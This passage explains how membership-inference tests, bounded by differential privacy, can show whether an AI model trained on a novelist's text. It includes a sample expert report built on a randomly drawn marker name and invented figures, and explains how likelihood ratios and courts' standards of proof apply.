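where a smaller ε means stronger protection and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no test can find more than about 0.27% of members, plus δ. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of almost 300%, which is no limit at all. The guarantee is also weaker for people with several records in the data, so the developer should state ε and what it counted as one record.

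### A model report of a test result

The table shows how an expert could report a positive result on the novelist's second book, in which she had printed one hotel name drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The figures are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The named version of the model learned from text that contained the printed hotel name |
| Unit | Any copy or quotation of the passage with that name; no particular file or edition |
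| Access | Token probabilities through the provider's API, with web search off; dates of all queries |
| Comparison data | The 999 unused names; the novelist published a hash of the list before the book came out, and a public lottery picked the printed name |
| Rule fixed in advance | Positive if the printed name ranks in the top ten by loss |
| Result | Fourth place |
| False-positive rate | 1%, guaranteed by the draw |
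| True-positive rate | 30%, from 60 positive results in 200 trials on open models that had learned from a marked book; may differ for this model |
| Likelihood ratio | About 30 |
| Other tests run | None |
| Alternatives not excluded | The provider held a licensed copy; it collected a reader's quotation; it trained on text from another model that had learned from the book |

The entry for the unit prevents the most common overstatement. The expert tested for the printed name, so the result supports only the claim that the provider used some text containing that name. To show that the provider used a pirated edition, the novelist would need further evidence, such as the provider's download records.

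If the judge initially thought there was a 5% chance that the provider had used the text, a likelihood ratio of 30 would raise it to 61%. It would raise a 50% chance to 97%. A probability of 61% might satisfy an English civil court, which asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, but probably not a German one, which requires the judge to be convinced.

The novelist's first book has no marker, so the expert would have to change several entries in the report. Under "false-positive rate", the expert might write "1% on 1,000 comparison passages; unknown for this novel". The expert should then give no likelihood ratio for the novel, and should add near-duplicates and differences in date or style to the alternatives not excluded. The novelist could still attach the report to a request for the provider's records.
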